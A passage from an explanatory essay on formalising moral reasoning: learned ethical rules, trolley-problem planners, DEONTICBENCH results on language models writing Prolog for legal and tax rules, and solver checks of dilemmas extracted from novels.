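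Dyoub and colleagues favour learning the rules from examples instead. In *inductive logic programming*, the modeller supplies background knowledge and a set of cases with correct and incorrect answers. A program then searches for rules that imply the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. MedEthEx, a system that advises on medical dilemmas, used this method to learn when one action takes precedence over another. The method needs far fewer examples than most machine learning, and it produces rules that people can read and correct. It still requires human judgement, because somebody has to choose the cases and decide which answers count as correct.

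**Real scenes involve many facts.** To find the best outcome under the utilitarian principle, the system by Krarup and colleagues lists every combination of facts and searches for a plan that achieves the most valuable one. Their trolley model has three facts and therefore eight combinations. With 30 facts, there would be more than a billion. The search can stop early if a valuable combination is achievable, but in the worst case it has to try them all. A machine needs to model only the relevant part of a scene, and Hank's nine kinds of fluent are enough for his decision. But it is hard to know in advance what is relevant. If a modeller left out an emergency brake, the program would be short and fast but could not find the best option.

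**A valid derivation can make a bad premise more convincing.** When the triple-effect rule permits the throw from the footbridge because the modeller wrote the man's death as a later step, every line of the derivation is correct, and people may trust the result more than they would trust the same claim in prose. A derivation does list its premises, so readers who know the notation and have time to check can dispute them more easily than the unstated assumptions in an essay or a language model's answer. The participants in the robot study had to predict verdicts, not find mistakes, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary users would notice a false premise. A simple experiment could test this by planting false facts in some of the explanations and comparing how often people find them with how often they distrust a bare verdict.

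### Letting a language model write the program

Language models might be able to write the action description. The model would translate a description of the scene into facts and rules, and a solver would derive the verdict from them. This would combine the model's ability to handle ordinary language with the solver's exact reasoning.

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, tested this division of labour on 6,232 tasks about legal and commercial rules. They gave models the text of the rules and the facts of a case, and asked for a program in Prolog, a logic programming language from the 1970s. For comparison, the models also answered directly, without writing a program. The table gives the best score that any of eight general-purpose models achieved on a difficult subset of each kind of task:

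| Task | Prolog, with worked examples | Prolog, without examples | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 90.8 | 40.2 | 37.8 |
| Amount of tax owed | 33.1 | 44.4 | 41.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions about tax | 48.5 | 52.7 | 70.0 |
| Immigration appeals | 63.1 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Housing law | 46.8 | 46.0 | 32.1 |

The scores for the first two tasks are percentages of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which also go up to 100 and account for both false positives and false negatives. Each subset has only 28 to 80 cases, so small differences mean little.

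The solver clearly helped with housing law and seems to have hurt on the yes-or-no questions about tax. The impressive result for baggage fees depended on worked examples. Without them, writing a program was hardly better than answering directly. Dou and colleagues describe such examples only for the Prolog condition, so we can't tell how much they would have helped the direct answers. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study and may write better programs.

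Dou and colleagues examined cases in which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, and compared the generated programs with correct ones. In housing law, more than 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was entering a wrong fact, such as a person's filing status. For baggage fees, the most common errors were faulty arithmetic and wrong thresholds. Programming bugs were a major cause only in immigration appeals, where they accounted for up to 42% of the errors.

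A bug that stops a program from running is at least visible. A wrong rule or fact is not, because the solver accepts it and returns an answer with a complete derivation. All these kinds of error could occur in a trolley scene:

| Error | What it would look like in a trolley program |
|---|---|
| Wrong rule | The model writes the triple-effect clause when the user asked for double effect. |
| Wrong fact | It overlooks that Ned's side track rejoins the main one, so the program permits him to change the switch. |
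| Wrong number | It writes one `h1` for "a couple of workers". |
| Bug | It forgets to put `m` back after the trolley has passed, so the switch has no position. |

A further difficulty is that moral dilemmas, unlike most tax questions, often have no agreed answer, and careful modellers can reasonably write different programs for the same dilemma. Dou and colleagues could detect errors because every task had a known answer and a reference program. A language model translating the footbridge case would have to represent the collision and the death as either one event or two, and the output would not necessarily mention that choice.

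A solver can catch some bad translations. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues needed genuine dilemmas for their training, so they had a larger Gemma model extract conflicts of duty from classic novels such as *Les Misérables*. For each conflict, the model wrote a formal premise P, which describes the situation, and two duties, D1 and D2. The solver Z3 then checked three conditions:

- P and D1 can be true together.
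- P and D2 can be true together.
- P, D1 and D2 cannot all be true together.

A candidate that meets these conditions is a dilemma in the sense that either duty can be fulfilled, but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. Without this check, the other 29 might have entered the training data even though both duties could be fulfilled together or one could not be fulfilled at all.

The check covers only the formulas, so it cannot show whether they represent the story accurately. In the bystander case, P could be that the trolley takes exactly one of the two tracks, D1 that it must not take the main track, and D2 that it must not take the side track. These formulas pass all three tests. They would still pass if the original story mentioned an emergency brake that the model left out, even though the brake would let the bystander fulfil both duties.

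If several models translate the same story independently, their programs may lead to different verdicts, which would reveal some of these omissions but not those that all the models share. A person who knows the scene can look for shared omissions by reading the list of facts and available actions before the solver runs. This takes a minute for Hank's scene, but a realistic scene could require hundreds of lines, and the person would have to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong.
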